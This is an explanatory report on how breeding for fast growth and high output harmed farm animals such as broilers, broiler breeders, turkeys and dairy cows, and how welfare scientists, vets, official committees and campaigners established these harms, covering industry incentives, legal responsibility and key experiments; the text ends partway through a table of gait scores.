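# Who found the harms of intensive livestock breeding: welfare scientists, veterinarians and campaigners as outside detectors

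## How is livestock breeding organised, and who counts as an outside detector?

Livestock breeding means choosing which farm animals become the parents of the next generation. Farmers have done this since domestication, and for most of that time they chose by eye. Since the middle of the twentieth century, specialist firms and national recording schemes have done much of it with measurements and statistics, and output has risen. A broiler (a chicken bred and reared for meat) took 120 days to reach 1.5 kg in the 1950s and now takes fewer than 30, according to the European Commission's *On the impact of genetic selection on the welfare of chickens* (2016). Laying hens went from about 230 eggs per laying cycle in the 1960s to more than 300, according to *Opinion on the welfare implications of breeding and breeding technologies* (2012) by the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, the UK's official advisers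 on farm animals.

The same selection also unintentionally produced lameness, chronic hunger, difficult births and other harms. University welfare scientists, veterinary bodies, official committees and campaign groups, all outside the breeding business, brought many of these harms to public notice. How much credit they deserve depends partly on what breeders and farmers could see for themselves, which depends on how the trade works.

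### From elite lines to the farm

Modern livestock breeding takes its purest form in the chicken business. A breeding company keeps a set of pure lines, each selected for its own mix of traits, in buildings with strict precautions against disease. It spreads them over several sites so that one outbreak cannot wipe out the stock. Selected birds from these lines produce great-grandparents, which produce grandparents, which produce the parent birds, known in the trade as broiler breeders. Their eggs hatch into the chickens that people eat. The intermediate generations cross the lines and multiply the numbers. The farmer receives day-old chicks of a particular strain, such as Aviagen's Ross 308, and a genetic change in the pure lines takes at least four years to reach them.

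A small number of breeding birds determines the genetics of a very large number of others. UK farms rear about 1.1 billion broilers a year. More than 70% of the chicken, turkey and duck meat eaten worldwide comes from UK breeding stock, according to an estimate in *Opinion on breeding and breeding technologies in commercial livestock agriculture* (2026) by the Animal Welfare Committee, the successor to the Farm Animal Welfare Committee. Below the breeding company, ownership varies. In the UK, France, Italy and Spain, one firm commonly owns the birds throughout and pays the farmer a set rate to rear them, while Dutch and Belgian farmers own their birds and carry the market risk. Under either system, the person looking after the birds did not choose their parents and has limited access to the criteria used to select them.

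A few international companies also control most UK pig and salmon breeding. Sheep breeding is nearly the opposite. Britain has more than 60 native sheep breeds, spread over many small flocks, and only 1–2% of flocks use artificial insemination. Many farmers still buy a ram at auction, largely on looks and price. Individual farmers also make most of the breeding decisions in suckler beef, where calves stay with their mothers until weaning.

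Dairy falls in between. The Holstein-Friesian makes up 90% of the UK dairy herd, and frozen semen lets a single bull father calves on many farms. But the dairy farmer picks the bull, and can use published national evaluations that cover lameness and mastitis (udder infection) as well as milk. Dairy and beef production also increasingly overlap. In 2024, 37% of the prime cattle slaughtered in Great Britain were dairy-beef animals, typically the calves of dairy cows and beef bulls. The choice of bull affects how hard the cow's labour is.

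For anyone trying to trace a harm, the biggest difference between these sectors is where the records are kept. Cattle and sheep data go into central databases, but poultry, pig and salmon companies keep their pedigrees, measurements and genomic data in-house. When the European Commission was preparing its report, the broiler companies declined to disclose details of their breeding sites or birds, mainly citing commercial sensitivity. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee observed that public concern centres on pigs and poultry, and thought the secrecy might be one reason.

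The people who see the animals on farms are therefore mostly not the people who hold the pedigrees. Breeding companies try to learn how their animals perform on farms by placing relatives of their elite stock on "monitor farms" with ordinary commercial conditions and by collecting performance figures from customers. But in 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee recommended that the industry build robust systems for farmers to report welfare problems to breeding companies, which suggests that the existing channels convey growth and feed figures better than complaints.

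### How selecting for one trait changes another

Most genes affect more than one part of the body, and genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to travel together. If a breeder keeps only the fastest-growing birds, those birds also carry more than their share of whatever else goes with fast growth. Geneticists call the resulting change in the other trait a correlated response. Write x for the trait under selection and y for the trait that comes along with it. The expected change in y per generation is then

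CR = i × h_x × h_y × r_g × σ_y

where

- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate in trait x, in standard deviations;
- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, heritability being the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic differences;
- r_g is the genetic correlation, between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the genetic influences on x and y run together;
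- σ_y is the standard deviation of y, the ordinary spread between animals.

In the formula, multiplying i by h_x gives the direct progress in x, in units of genetic standard deviations. Multiplying that by r_g gives the part that carries over to y, which is how *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs through breeding* sets out the calculation. The remaining terms, h_y and σ_y, convert the result into the units of y. Breeders use this sort of arithmetic routinely, often for benign purposes. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* applies it to beef cattle to estimate how selection on one set of traits would change cows' weight and their ability to stay in the herd.

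Take an invented case. Trait x is growth, and y is a leg-weakness score on which higher is worse, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The breeder keeps roughly the best sixth of the candidates, so i is about 1.5. Let h_x be 0.6, h_y 0.4 and the genetic correlation a modest 0.3. Then

1.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.08 points a generation,

or about 22 points in 20 generations if the conditions hold. That is more than two standard deviations. On a bell curve, the average bird of generation 20 would have ranked among the worst 2% of the birds the breeder started with.

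Yet the change in any single generation does not look alarming. A shift of 1.08 points is about a ninth of the ordinary difference between one bird and the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would have to score around 1,350 birds from each of two successive generations, in the same way and under the same conditions. On farms, feed, lighting and ventilation change from year to year, partly to suit the new birds, and any of these changes can hide the drift or mimic it. Farmers also do not normally have birds from 20 generations ago for comparison. People judge an animal against the ones they remember, and that standard slides too. The Animal Welfare Committee uses the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for a similar slide in standards of care.

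The committee describes some traits that worsen a little each generation and others that reach a "tipping point", where a defect suddenly appears in a large part of the population. Steady genetic change could produce a tipping point if the defect appears only past a threshold. Suppose a bird in the invented flock becomes visibly lame only when its score is 30 points above the original average. About 1 bird in 740 is lame at the start, 1 in 36 after ten generations, and 1 in 5 after twenty. Most of the increase comes in the second ten generations, even though the genetic change is equally fast throughout.

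None of this makes harm inevitable. Genetic correlations vary a good deal. The one between body weight and foot-pad dermatitis (sores on the feet) is low, so breeders can improve foot health without giving up much growth. Even where the correlation is unfavourable, they can select on an index that includes both traits, though each trait then improves more slowly than it would if selected for alone. *Selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* covers 25 years of such selection in three commercial lines, and reports considerable improvement in the birds' legs despite correlations with body weight that were "generally somewhat unfavourable". The formula describes what happens by default to a trait nobody is measuring. *The role of breeding and genetics in the welfare of farm animals* (2012) points out that newer genomic tools can speed up unwanted changes as well as deliberate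 improvements.

### What counts as a breeding harm

In its *Report on the Welfare Implications of Animal Breeding and Breeding Technologies* (2004), the Farm Animal Welfare Council defined welfare to include an animal's health and physical condition, its mental state, its biological fitness and its ability to cope with its surroundings. Disease is the easiest kind of harm to count, and the Council's successor, the Animal Welfare Committee, found that people in industry and universities often treated good health as the same as good welfare.

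Broiler breeders, the parent birds of meat chickens, carry the genes for fast growth but have to live far longer than their offspring. If they eat as much as they want, they become overweight and prone to lameness, so farms ration their feed. The ration meets their nutritional needs but leaves them hungry. *Breeding for better welfare* traces both the health problem and the hunger to selection for growth, efficiency and meat yield. In a flock record that listed only deaths and lameness, rationing would look like a complete success.

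The other distinction is between breeding harms, which come from how people breed animals, and husbandry harms, which come from how people keep them. The calving difficulty of Belgian Blue cattle is clearly a breeding harm. They carry a mutation that causes extreme muscling, and many of the cows need a caesarean to calve, which better bedding or feed will not change. Contact dermatitis in broilers comes mostly from wet litter, although susceptibility is partly heritable.

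Much of the rest results from both breeding and care. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee argued that a cow giving more than 11,000 litres of milk per lactation can live as well as a lower-yielding one if she gets specialised feed and skilled care, but is liable to disease if she does not. A workable test of whether breeding contributed to her illness is to hold the care constant and change the strain. If the harm shrinks, breeding was one of its causes, even if better care would have shrunk it too. By that test, an animal that stays well only under excellent management has a breeding harm wherever management is average, as it often is on real farms.

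### Who is outside, and what it takes to find a harm

In this report, an outside detector is a person or body that reports a breeding harm and neither sells the breeding stock nor earns a living from the animals. This clearly includes campaign groups and excludes breeding companies, but several of the most important witnesses are harder to classify.

Welfare scientists often depend on industry for money or for access to birds, and the Animal Welfare Committee wants industry and government to jointly fund more of their research. A scientist on such a grant still draws a university salary and sells no chicks, so it seems fair to count her as outside if she discloses the funding and is free to publish. Farm vets are independent professionals, but farmers pay them, and in herds of heavily muscled cattle part of that payment is for caesareans. On a strict reading, they fail the definition. A national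 veterinary association is further removed from the industry, though many of its members are farm vets. Official committees also have ties to industry. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee wrote that its links with UK-based breeding companies were "important and valued greatly", and its successor took evidence from Aviagen and Cobb-Vantress as well as from Compassion in World Farming and Animal Aid.

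A broader definition of "outside detector" makes it easier to conclude that outsiders found the harms, so it matters who was paying the detectors in each case.

The meaning of "found" matters just as much, because the word covers three separate achievements. First, somebody has to notice the harm, which may require only careful observation of a lame bird. Second, somebody has to attribute it to breeding by comparing strains, using family records, or both. Third, somebody has to get the companies or governments able to act on the harm to accept publicly that it is real and that breeding contributes to it. The detection lag is the time between the start of the selection that causes a harm and this public acknowledgement.

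An industry can notice a harm without establishing whether breeding caused it. Before 2004 the British poultry industry surveyed lameness in its own broilers, but the Farm Animal Welfare Council could not tell from the results whether changes in the birds' legs came from breeding or from better husbandry, because the survey had not collected enough information about conditions on the farms. Firms can also attribute a harm to breeding in private. Some breeding companies were already selecting for leg health in the 1970s, so they had evidently noticed a weakness and concluded that genes had something to do with it, whether or not anyone outside heard about it.

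## Why did breeders and farmers have weak reasons to document the harms?

A breeding company has to measure leg weakness to select for stronger legs, so some companies must have held figures on it for decades. Farm workers walk among the birds and remove the ones that cannot stand. Ignorance therefore explains only some of the long silence about breeding harms. The rest has more to do with how breeders and farmers earn their money, and what they would risk by making a record of the harms that others could read.

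### What each party sees, pays for and stands to lose

The breeding company knows the most about its animals, but it recovers the cost of measuring and record-keeping by selling parent stock to meat companies, which want growth, yield and low feed bills. The Farm Animal Welfare Council noted in 2004 that breeders calculate their selection indexes to reach an economic optimum, so a firm that put health first might sell an animal that falls short of it. Publishing bad news also puts a company at a disadvantage. Genetic changes take years to reach farms, so a company that announced a leg problem today would have to keep selling birds with that problem until the correction arrived, while rivals whose birds might be no better could keep quiet.

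The multiplier sells day-old chicks, so it does not see them go lame. It does see the hunger of its own parent birds, but it gains financially from rationing their feed, which lowers the feed bill and keeps the birds fertile. Publishing a study of hunger in its flocks would give critics evidence about a practice it cannot simply stop.

Growers see the most suffering but often have no say over which strain they raise. A British grower who rears a meat company's birds at a set rate gains little by proving that they are badly bred. He may lose a good deal by recording many lame birds, because lameness looks at first like bad husbandry and the law holds the keeper responsible for the animals' welfare. Suspicion would fall on him before it fell on the breeder.

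Even farmers who care about their animals can have weak reasons to document harms. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Economics and Farm Animal Welfare* (2011) concluded that most farmers do not aim only to maximise profit, and care about their animals, their way of life and the opinion of their peers. But it also found that every livestock sector had many years of low or negative farm income over the previous two decades, and noted that treating one sick animal can cost more than the animal is worth. Few farmers in that position will pay for a survey whose results they cannot act on.

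Supermarkets buy carcasses, cuts and eggs, and ask for uniform size, good appearance and a low price. A retailer that printed a lameness rate on its standard chicken would discourage customers from buying its main product. It has more reason to advertise a premium line, as some retailers do. Better welfare can add little to the retail price. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee cites an estimate that banning stalls for pregnant sows raised the cost of producing pigmeat in the UK by 5%, which a 1% rise in the retail price would have covered. Yet too little of any premium reached the farm to encourage much investment, partly because retailers pushed prices down and often refused long contracts.

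The remaining group is shoppers, who pay for the whole chain but see only the packaged product. In a survey of 600 people in Great Britain, 96% agreed that people have a moral obligation to safeguard animals' welfare, but only 38% felt well informed about how farms treat them. Across the EU in 2007, 85% of respondents said they knew little about farming practice. Many shoppers would rather leave the matter to the retailer. Free-range eggs are the main exception, which the Committee explains by saying that the difference between a cage and a field is easy to grasp, the law requires a label, and the price of eggs has little effect on how many people buy. Breeding has no such label, and shoppers can't tell by looking at a chicken breast whether the bird was lame.

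Shoppers nevertheless influence breeding, usually without knowing it. In the 1970s, marketing encouraged the British belief that brown eggs were healthier or more likely to be free-range. About 90% of eggs sold in the UK still come from brown hens, according to the Animal Welfare Committee. Yet some white strains may peck one another's feathers less, and can lay for 100 weeks instead of 78. If brown hens do peck more, shoppers' preference for brown eggs has helped the problem persist.

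### What the accounts leave out

An example shows how a competent manager can miss a large harm. All its figures are invented. A meat company rears a flock of 30,000 broilers and switches to a faster-growing strain, which earns it an extra 5p a bird:

30,000 × £0.05 = £1,500.

More of the new birds break down, and the grower culls 300 more than he did before. At £1.50 each, they cost

300 × £1.50 = £450.

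The company is £1,050 better off. If 15% of the remaining 29,700 birds walk in pain but still eat, grow and reach slaughter weight, 4,455 birds are lame. The accounts don't record their lameness, so a manager who relies on those figures should order the same strain again.

The gain would disappear only if the extra culls reached 1,000, more than three times the number in the example, or if each lame bird lost about 24p, nearly a sixth of its value. Smaller losses would still leave a gain, so they go unnoticed.

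Measuring lameness would not be expensive. At two minutes a bird, one person could score the gait of 150 randomly chosen birds in five hours and estimate the proportion that are lame to within about six percentage points. But the company would have little use for the result, because a farm manager who loses nothing when a bird limps has no reason to pay more for a chick that will not. Economists sometimes argue that firms with good figures will publish them and let buyers assume the worst of firms that don't, but this works only if buyers will pay for a better figure.

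Economists call a harm that falls on somebody outside a transaction an externality, and the Farm Animal Welfare Committee classed farm animal suffering as one, like industrial pollution. Such harm affects the market only when it changes what a producer earns or spends. Farmers have good reason to count the breeding harms that do this quickly. A cow with mastitis, for example, gives less milk and needs a vet. The estimated annual cost of 34 common livestock diseases in Britain, including lameness-type disorders, ranged from under £1 million to £180 million per disease.

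The agricultural economist John McInerney drew the general relationship between animal welfare and output as a curve. When people first take animals into their care, food, shelter and protection from predators improve both. Beyond a certain point, further output comes from crowding, drugs and genetic selection, and welfare falls as output rises. Eventually the animals are in such poor condition that output falls too. On this hypothetical curve, the invented flock is somewhere between the peak of welfare and the peak of output, where animals get steadily worse off while the accounts improve.

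A buyer can change this by paying for the missing measurement. The Milk Marketing Board, a former public body, began paying British dairy farmers less for milk with more white blood cells, and private dairies continued the practice. Dairies regularly sampled each farm's tank and tested a random selection of the samples, so farmers could not prepare for the test. The original aim was milk with a longer shelf life, but the count also helped farmers and vets measure mastitis. In its *Opinion on Policy Instruments for Protecting and Improving Farm Animal Welfare* (2008), the Farm Animal Welfare Council had no doubt that the payments had reduced the disease, though it gave no figures. Farmers accepted the scheme because machines counted the cells accurately. The Council judged the available measures of lameness too unreliable to base payments on. Farmers thus got a measure of mastitis partly because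 buyers wanted milk that kept longer, and buyers had no comparable commercial reason to pay for a measure of lameness.

### What breeding companies learn and whom they tell

Breeding companies have not always known how their animals fared on ordinary farms. In 2004 the Farm Animal Welfare Council found that companies tested new strains under tightly controlled conditions and very high standards of management. Problems often appeared only after the sale, on farms with poorer conditions or less skilled staff, some of whom ignored the company's guidelines. The Council called the shortage of accurate health and welfare records from farms "a serious constraint" on improving welfare through breeding. State inspectors did not fill this gap, because they were looking for the worst farms rather than slow changes in the average, and a farm could go many years without a visit.

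Part of this criticism is now out of date. Poultry breeders also run trials in ordinary commercial conditions, and the Animal Welfare Committee notes that the stocking density, litter and water in these trials may not meet the standards of some assurance schemes. The companies must learn a lot from them about how a strain copes with mediocre care. But the Committee concluded in 2026 that industry stakeholders tend not to publish in peer-reviewed journals, and encouraged them to do so. The excuse that nobody had tested the birds under farm conditions is therefore weaker than it was in 2004, but outsiders are not much better able to see the results.

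Breeding companies reply that they practise "balanced breeding", selecting for health, fertility and robustness alongside output, and that this pays because sick and infertile animals cost money. They also share their findings through trade publications and advice to farmers. The Committee accepted that using these channels did not make the work less important. It also described customers in the poultry trade reporting to the breeding companies on welfare as well as productivity.

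There is good evidence that health pays, at least for dairy cows. From the 1970s, Scandinavian breeders set out to improve health as well as production. They linked the milk-recording and artificial insemination databases, and later added vets' treatment reports. In the Farm Animal Welfare Council's account, mastitis declined steadily. Although milk yield rose more slowly, selecting on the combined index also produced a total economic gain 10–25% greater than selecting on a single trait.

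The Scandinavian case applies only partly to chickens, for two reasons. First, Scandinavian farming has a cooperative structure, which the Council thought had made it easier to share records, whereas British poultry companies compete with one another and guard theirs. Second, owners have a stronger financial reason to protect the health of animals that live longer. A dairy cow has to stay sound through several years of milking, and her owner pays for each bout of lameness. A broiler has to stay on its feet for only a few weeks, and pain near the end may cost its owner almost nothing.

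When companies share results by other routes, they do so mostly with their customers. A farmer can use a company's advice on lighting or feed without knowing how many birds the company tested, how it scored them or which results it left out, but a university scientist would need to know all three. In 2004 the Council accepted that broiler breeders had changed their selection programmes in response to leg problems, but wanted assurance that the changes had helped the birds. It proposed using data that companies already held, provided that a body everyone considered independent did the analysis. More than twenty years later, campaign groups told the Animal Welfare Committee that the industry still put too much weight on profit and productivity. Neither side can easily prove its case unless the companies publish their data.

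### The problem of many hands

Even if somebody publishes the number of lame birds, it may still be unclear who is responsible for them. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever was at the top and blaming the whole group, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently.

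Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see it, and others are less likely to hold them to it. Hardly anyone keeps careful records of a harm they regard as someone else's responsibility.

Everyone involved in producing, selling or buying a lame chicken has an excuse. The breeding company can reply that the bird walks well if the farmer follows the manual. The grower did not choose the strain. The meat company did, but its competitors would have undercut it if it had chosen a slower-growing one, and the supermarket can say much the same about its own competitors. The shopper can say they bought only one chicken. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuse behind most of these replies, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and shows that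 it excuses too much, because each person can point to another until nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did.

His remedy is to count an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it had no substitutes been available. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly than "lameness in British chickens", which nobody in particular caused. For example, a particular firm may have sold a strain without checking how it walked on ordinary farms, and a particular buyer may have chosen that strain after seeing that its legs were worse. Ignorance does not excuse anyone who arranged not to know, or who failed to check what a competent person in the job would have checked.

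Thompson was mainly thinking of single organisations, and the livestock trade is a harder case. A minister can order people in a government department to share what they know, and a chief executive can do the same in an oil company. Nobody has that authority over all of a breeding company, an independent grower and a supermarket. They deal with one another through contracts, and a contract for chicks or carcasses will not cover pain unless one of the parties wants it to. The result is diffuse responsibility, in which many parties contribute to a harm and none is clearly answerable for it.

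### Whom the law holds responsible

The law could in principle settle the matter by naming who is responsible. European Directive 98/58/EC, which Britain wrote into its regulations, prohibits breeding procedures that cause or are likely to cause suffering or injury to "any of the animals concerned". In England this rule is now Paragraph 28 of a schedule to the Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007. It exempts procedures likely to cause only minimal or momentary suffering, or to require interventions that do no lasting injury.

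Under paragraph 29, also from the directive, people may keep animals for farming only "if it can reasonably be expected", on the basis of their genotype (genetic make-up) or phenotype (observable characteristics), that they can live "without any detrimental effect on their health or welfare". This farm rule comes closest to describing a breeding harm, but the duty falls on whoever keeps the animal. For a lame broiler, that is the grower, who may have had no choice of strain. The breeding company keeps animals too, but those in its own buildings live under expert care. Paragraph 28 looks like a better way to hold the breeder responsible, though its wording does not settle whether "the animals concerned" include descendants kept by someone else several generations later.

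The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes both owners and keepers responsible for meeting an animal's needs, so a meat company remains responsible for birds it owns even when a contract grower looks after them. The firm that developed the breed and sold these birds' grandparents has no such responsibility for them. The 2007 regulations do not cover farmed fish, although salmon breeding is as concentrated as poultry breeding.

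In 2004 the Farm Animal Welfare Council knew of no case of the directive's breeding rules being used successfully to restrict a breeding procedure. It also found no member state with a detailed system for regulating commercial livestock breeding. German law defined the forbidden results most fully. It banned breeding vertebrates if the breeder should expect offspring with missing or deformed body parts that would cause them pain, suffering or harm. The ban also covered behavioural abnormalities, and animals that could be kept only in conditions that made them suffer. The Council considered it a significant gap that Britain lacked an adequate framework for interpreting and enforcing the directive.

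Later litigation did not shift the burden. In 2023, according to The Grocer, the High Court held that keepers of fast-growing chickens had to provide suitable conditions for them. In *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), the Court of Appeal read Paragraph 29 as barring only animals that would suffer however they were kept.

Parliament has legislated to place a duty further up the chain. Under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, developers of gene-edited farm animals in England would have to declare, before marketing an animal, that they do not expect the new trait to harm the health or welfare of the animal or its qualifying progeny. They would also have to supply evidence for an independent advisory body to assess. The system was not yet running for animals in April 2026, because ministers still had to make the detailed regulations. A company that reaches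 the same growth rate by ordinary selection needs no such declaration, even though ordinary selection produced the harms described so far.

### Does it help to make everyone responsible?

The Animal Welfare Committee says that "all stakeholders, not just farmers and breeding companies" should share responsibility for animals' welfare. There is a good case for this, because no one in the supply chain can trace a harm to its genetic source and pay to correct it alone. The breeding company has the pedigrees, the grower has the lame birds, the slaughterhouse sees the carcasses and the retailer controls much of the money. A rule that put all the responsibility on the breeding company would also excuse careless farmers.

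A distinction made by the philosophers Braham and van Hees helps to test the Committee's statement. Responsibility is fragmented when people answer for different features of an outcome. There is a responsibility void when their combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Fragmented responsibility can work well. In Scandinavia, vets reported treatments and breeding organisations used the reports to choose bulls, so each had a separate job that somebody could check. The British dairies tested the milk and the farmers controlled the infection. A general duty on everybody to care about welfare is different, because each party can meet it by expressing concern and waiting for the others. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it".

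The Committee's more detailed recommendations fall between these extremes. It calls for industry to build reporting systems for farmers, which is a definite task. But "industry" includes thousands of businesses, and no named firm will be at fault if the systems never appear. The Committee also wants stakeholders to make their data freely available "where possible", but it accepts that some of the data are commercially sensitive, so a company could comply and release very little.

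The work of documenting lameness could be divided more clearly. For each strain, the breeding company could publish the proportion of birds lame at slaughter weight, measured on a random sample of its customers' farms. Growers would have to let the scorers onto their farms, and in return would have evidence that their neighbours had the same trouble with the same birds. Meat companies and retailers would have to disclose which strains they bought. The 4,455 birds in the invented flock would then count towards a named company's figure, which buyers could compare with a competitor's.

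Somebody would still have to check the scoring. Thompson proposes appointing specific overseers whom the public can blame if they fail to watch for faults in the system. He wants them to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the most useful knowledge often comes from long experience and friendships inside the organisation. The conflict is acute in poultry breeding, because the companies own the pure lines and the pedigrees, and scientists who want to study either have to ask the companies for access.

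## How did welfare scientists show that breeding was the cause?

In 1993 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, Britain's official adviser on farm animals, warned ministers about disease, pain and injury in livestock, and blamed the drive for higher output through changes to "breeding, feeding and housing". Its *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993) called for urgent research on leg disorders in meat birds. Because breeding, feeding and housing had changed together, anyone who took up the request had to find a way to separate their effects.

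A new strain often comes with changes in feed, lighting and stocking density, and a faster-growing bird is also heavier at any given age and is slaughtered younger. Surveys of commercial flocks had shown that lameness was common, but not which of these changes caused it.

### Separating breed from housing

The cleanest solution is to rear each strain in each kind of housing. Suppose researchers do this with one fast and one slow strain, and find these invented rates of lameness:

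| | Standard housing | Better housing | Change with better housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast strain | 28% | 20% | −8 points |
| Slow strain | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
| Extra lameness in fast strain | 16 points | 12 points | |

The fast strain has 16 points more lameness than the slow strain in standard housing and 12 points more in better housing, so the average effect of breed is 14 points. Better housing reduces lameness by 8 points in the fast strain and 4 in the slow one, an average of 6. Statisticians call the 4-point difference between those reductions an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on the other factor, and in this case strain matters more in standard housing.

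Now suppose nobody ran the experiment. Twenty years ago a farm kept the slow strain in standard housing. It has since changed both, and its records show lameness rising from 12% to 20%. Write b for the increase that the new strain caused and h for the reduction that the new housing caused. The records give only

b − h = 8.

In the table, b is 16 and h is 8 if the strain changed first, while b is 12 and h is 4 if the housing changed first. But the records give only the difference, b − h = 8, so b = 8 and h = 0 would fit them equally well. So would b = 0 and h = −8, in which case the strain was harmless and the new housing made the birds lamer. Surveying a thousand farms that made the same two changes would measure the difference more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the strain from the effect of the housing.

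The same confusion can make slower-growing strains look better than they are. When a farm moves from the fast strain in standard housing to the slow strain in better housing, lameness falls from 28% to 8%, and an advertiser might attribute the whole 20-point drop to the change of strain.

Real interactions can be much larger than the invented one. In *Effects of different floor materials on the welfare and behaviour*, researchers reared fast- and slow-growing broilers on deep litter and on slatted floors, then scored the sores on their feet. By the end, 74% of the fast-growing birds on litter had sores, compared with 43% of the slow-growing birds. On slats, under 4% of either strain had them. Anyone who tested the birds only on slats would have concluded that breed made almost no difference to their feet.

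Commercial farms seldom keep every breed at every stocking density. Rayner, Newberry and colleagues (2020), in *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*, compared two slow breeds and a fast one at two densities, but only one of the slow breeds was kept at both. The fast birds, kept only at the higher density, had the highest mortality and the poorest walking ability. They fared worse than slow birds with the same amount of space, a comparison that isolates the effect of breed but doesn't show how much the fast birds would have gained from more room.

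All of these studies compare strains on sale at about the same time. To find out what decades of selection had done, researchers used unselected lines kept by the University of Alberta, which represented the broilers of 1957 and 1978. They reared 180 chicks from each line alongside 180 Ross 308 chicks of 2005, all on the same modern feed. Growth had increased by more than 400% since 1957, according to Groen Kennisnet's *Results obtained in broiler production* (2024), a page on a Dutch agricultural education site. Because the birds all ate the same feed, better feed could not explain the difference.

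### How hungry are the parent birds?

In *Assessment of Hunger in Growing Broiler Breeders*, Savory, Maros and Rutter (1993) measured how rationing affects broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens. From two weeks of age, some females received the commercial ration, some received twice that amount, and some ate as much as they wanted. Every third week, the researchers compared the rationed birds with freely fed ones that had gone without food for 3 to 72 hours. In each 16-minute test, a bird had to repeat an action to earn food, and the number of times it did so showed how much it wanted to eat.

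The researchers had intended to express a rationed bird's hunger as the number of hours a freely fed bird would have to fast to be equally hungry, but the rationed birds' hunger exceeded the scale. They calculated that between 8 and 20 weeks of age, birds on the commercial ration were 3.6 times as motivated to eat as freely fed birds after three days without food. Birds on double rations were still 1.9 times as motivated. The time since a rationed bird's last meal made no consistent difference, which suggests that the birds were hungry all day.

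The 3.6 figure does not measure suffering, and it is less certain than the general conclusion. When the researchers measured how fast the birds ate over ten minutes instead, they got a similar result for the double ration but not for the commercial one. Using food as the reward may also have been a flaw, since seeing and smelling it might have increased the birds' appetite.

Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, avoided this problem by removing the food. Rationed birds still crossed a runway of water to reach a platform covered in wood shavings, where they could forage but found nothing to eat. Physiological evidence supports the same conclusion. *Is broiler breeder welfare improved by using qualitative rather than quantitative food* cites several studies that found higher blood measures of stress in rationed birds. *Welfare of broilers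 on farm*, a European Food Safety Authority opinion, also reports fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning, and greater activity of genes associated with hunger.

None of these experiments varied the strain, so they show only that the ration causes the hunger. Breeding matters because feeding these birds more harms their fertility and health, a trade-off that Savory and his co-authors called a "welfare dilemma".

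Changing the parent strain would be a more direct test. In *Slow and steady wins the race*, Dixon (2020) notes that the mothers of slower-growing broilers are slower-growing or dwarf hens, which can eat more without growing too fast. Dixon suggests that these hens may suffer less from hunger. Little has changed for the standard strains since 1993. According to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* (2025), farms still ration young breeders to follow the breeding company's recommended growth curve, and some feed them only on alternate days.

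### Do bad hips hurt?

Dissection can show that a turkey's hip was damaged, but not whether it hurt. To investigate this, in 1991 Duncan and colleagues gave adult male turkeys an anti-inflammatory drug and watched whether they moved more. Birds in six pens received daily injections of the steroid betamethasone in the first week and salt water in the third, while birds in another six pens received them in the opposite order. The researchers could then compare each pen with itself, and reversing the order kept them from mistaking an effect of age or weather for an effect of the drug.

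The turkeys were more active of their own accord and moved faster in a test of sexual behaviour when they were on the steroid. Examination after death showed that they all had degenerative hip disease. The researchers concluded that the disease caused chronic pain, which made the birds less active.

This is good evidence of pain, but it has two weaknesses. *Footpad dermatitis and pain assessment in turkey poults* points out that betamethasone is a potent hormone-like drug that may change behaviour in other ways. Every bird also had bad hips, so the experiment could not show how the drug affected turkeys with good ones. *Assessment of pain during locomotion and the welfare of adult male turkeys* (Hocking, Bernard and Maxwell, 1999) later included males from traditional lines for comparison.

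The 1991 trial did not compare strains, so it could not have shown that breeding was the cause. In *Comparative development of antitrochanteric disease in male and female turkeys*, Hocking, Bernard and Wess dissected 688 limbs from traditional turkeys and from a modern sire line, the heavy kind of bird that fathers meat turkeys, at six ages from 8 to 54 weeks. A bearing surface of the hip joint degenerated in the modern line, increasingly so with age, but never in the traditional turkeys. Some of the modern birds had been fed less to keep their weight down, and their hips were in better condition, so breeding seems to have damaged the joint at least partly by making the birds heavy.

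Hocking and colleagues also found that the damage was not generally associated with lameness. Many of the damaged hips may not have hurt, or a bird that is sore on both sides may move less instead of limping, which would fit how Duncan's turkeys behaved when given the drug. The results apply best to breeding males, which live long enough for the disease to develop. Most turkeys reared for meat die much younger.

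### Fast and slow chickens side by side

Broilers offered a better chance to compare strains, because companies sell both fast- and slow-growing ones. In 2018 the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, commissioned a trial at Scotland's Rural College. Dixon reared 1,600 chicks there, 400 from each of four breeds: the Ross 308, the Cobb 500, the Hubbard Flex and a slower-growing bird, the Hubbard JA757. All received standard commercial feed and lived in 32 pens of 50, one breed to a pen. Because birds in a pen share the same floor and air, the trial is best treated as a comparison of eight pens per breed, not 400 independent birds.

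One person watched every bird walk and scored its gait from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to walk properly). A score of 3 means the bird has an obvious defect that hinders it, and researchers generally take this as a sign of pain. Both the paper and the RSPCA's *The Life of a Typical Meat Chicken* (2020) identify the fast-growing breeds only by letter.

| | Slow breed | Fast breed A | Fast breed B | Fast breed C |
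|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait score 3 or worse at 2.2 kg | 4% | 27% | 19% | 16% |
| Gait score 3 or worse at 2.5 kg | 17% | 49% | 38% | 36% |
| Died or culled, all causes | 5% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Birds culled for lameness | 4 | 17 | 12 | 1 |
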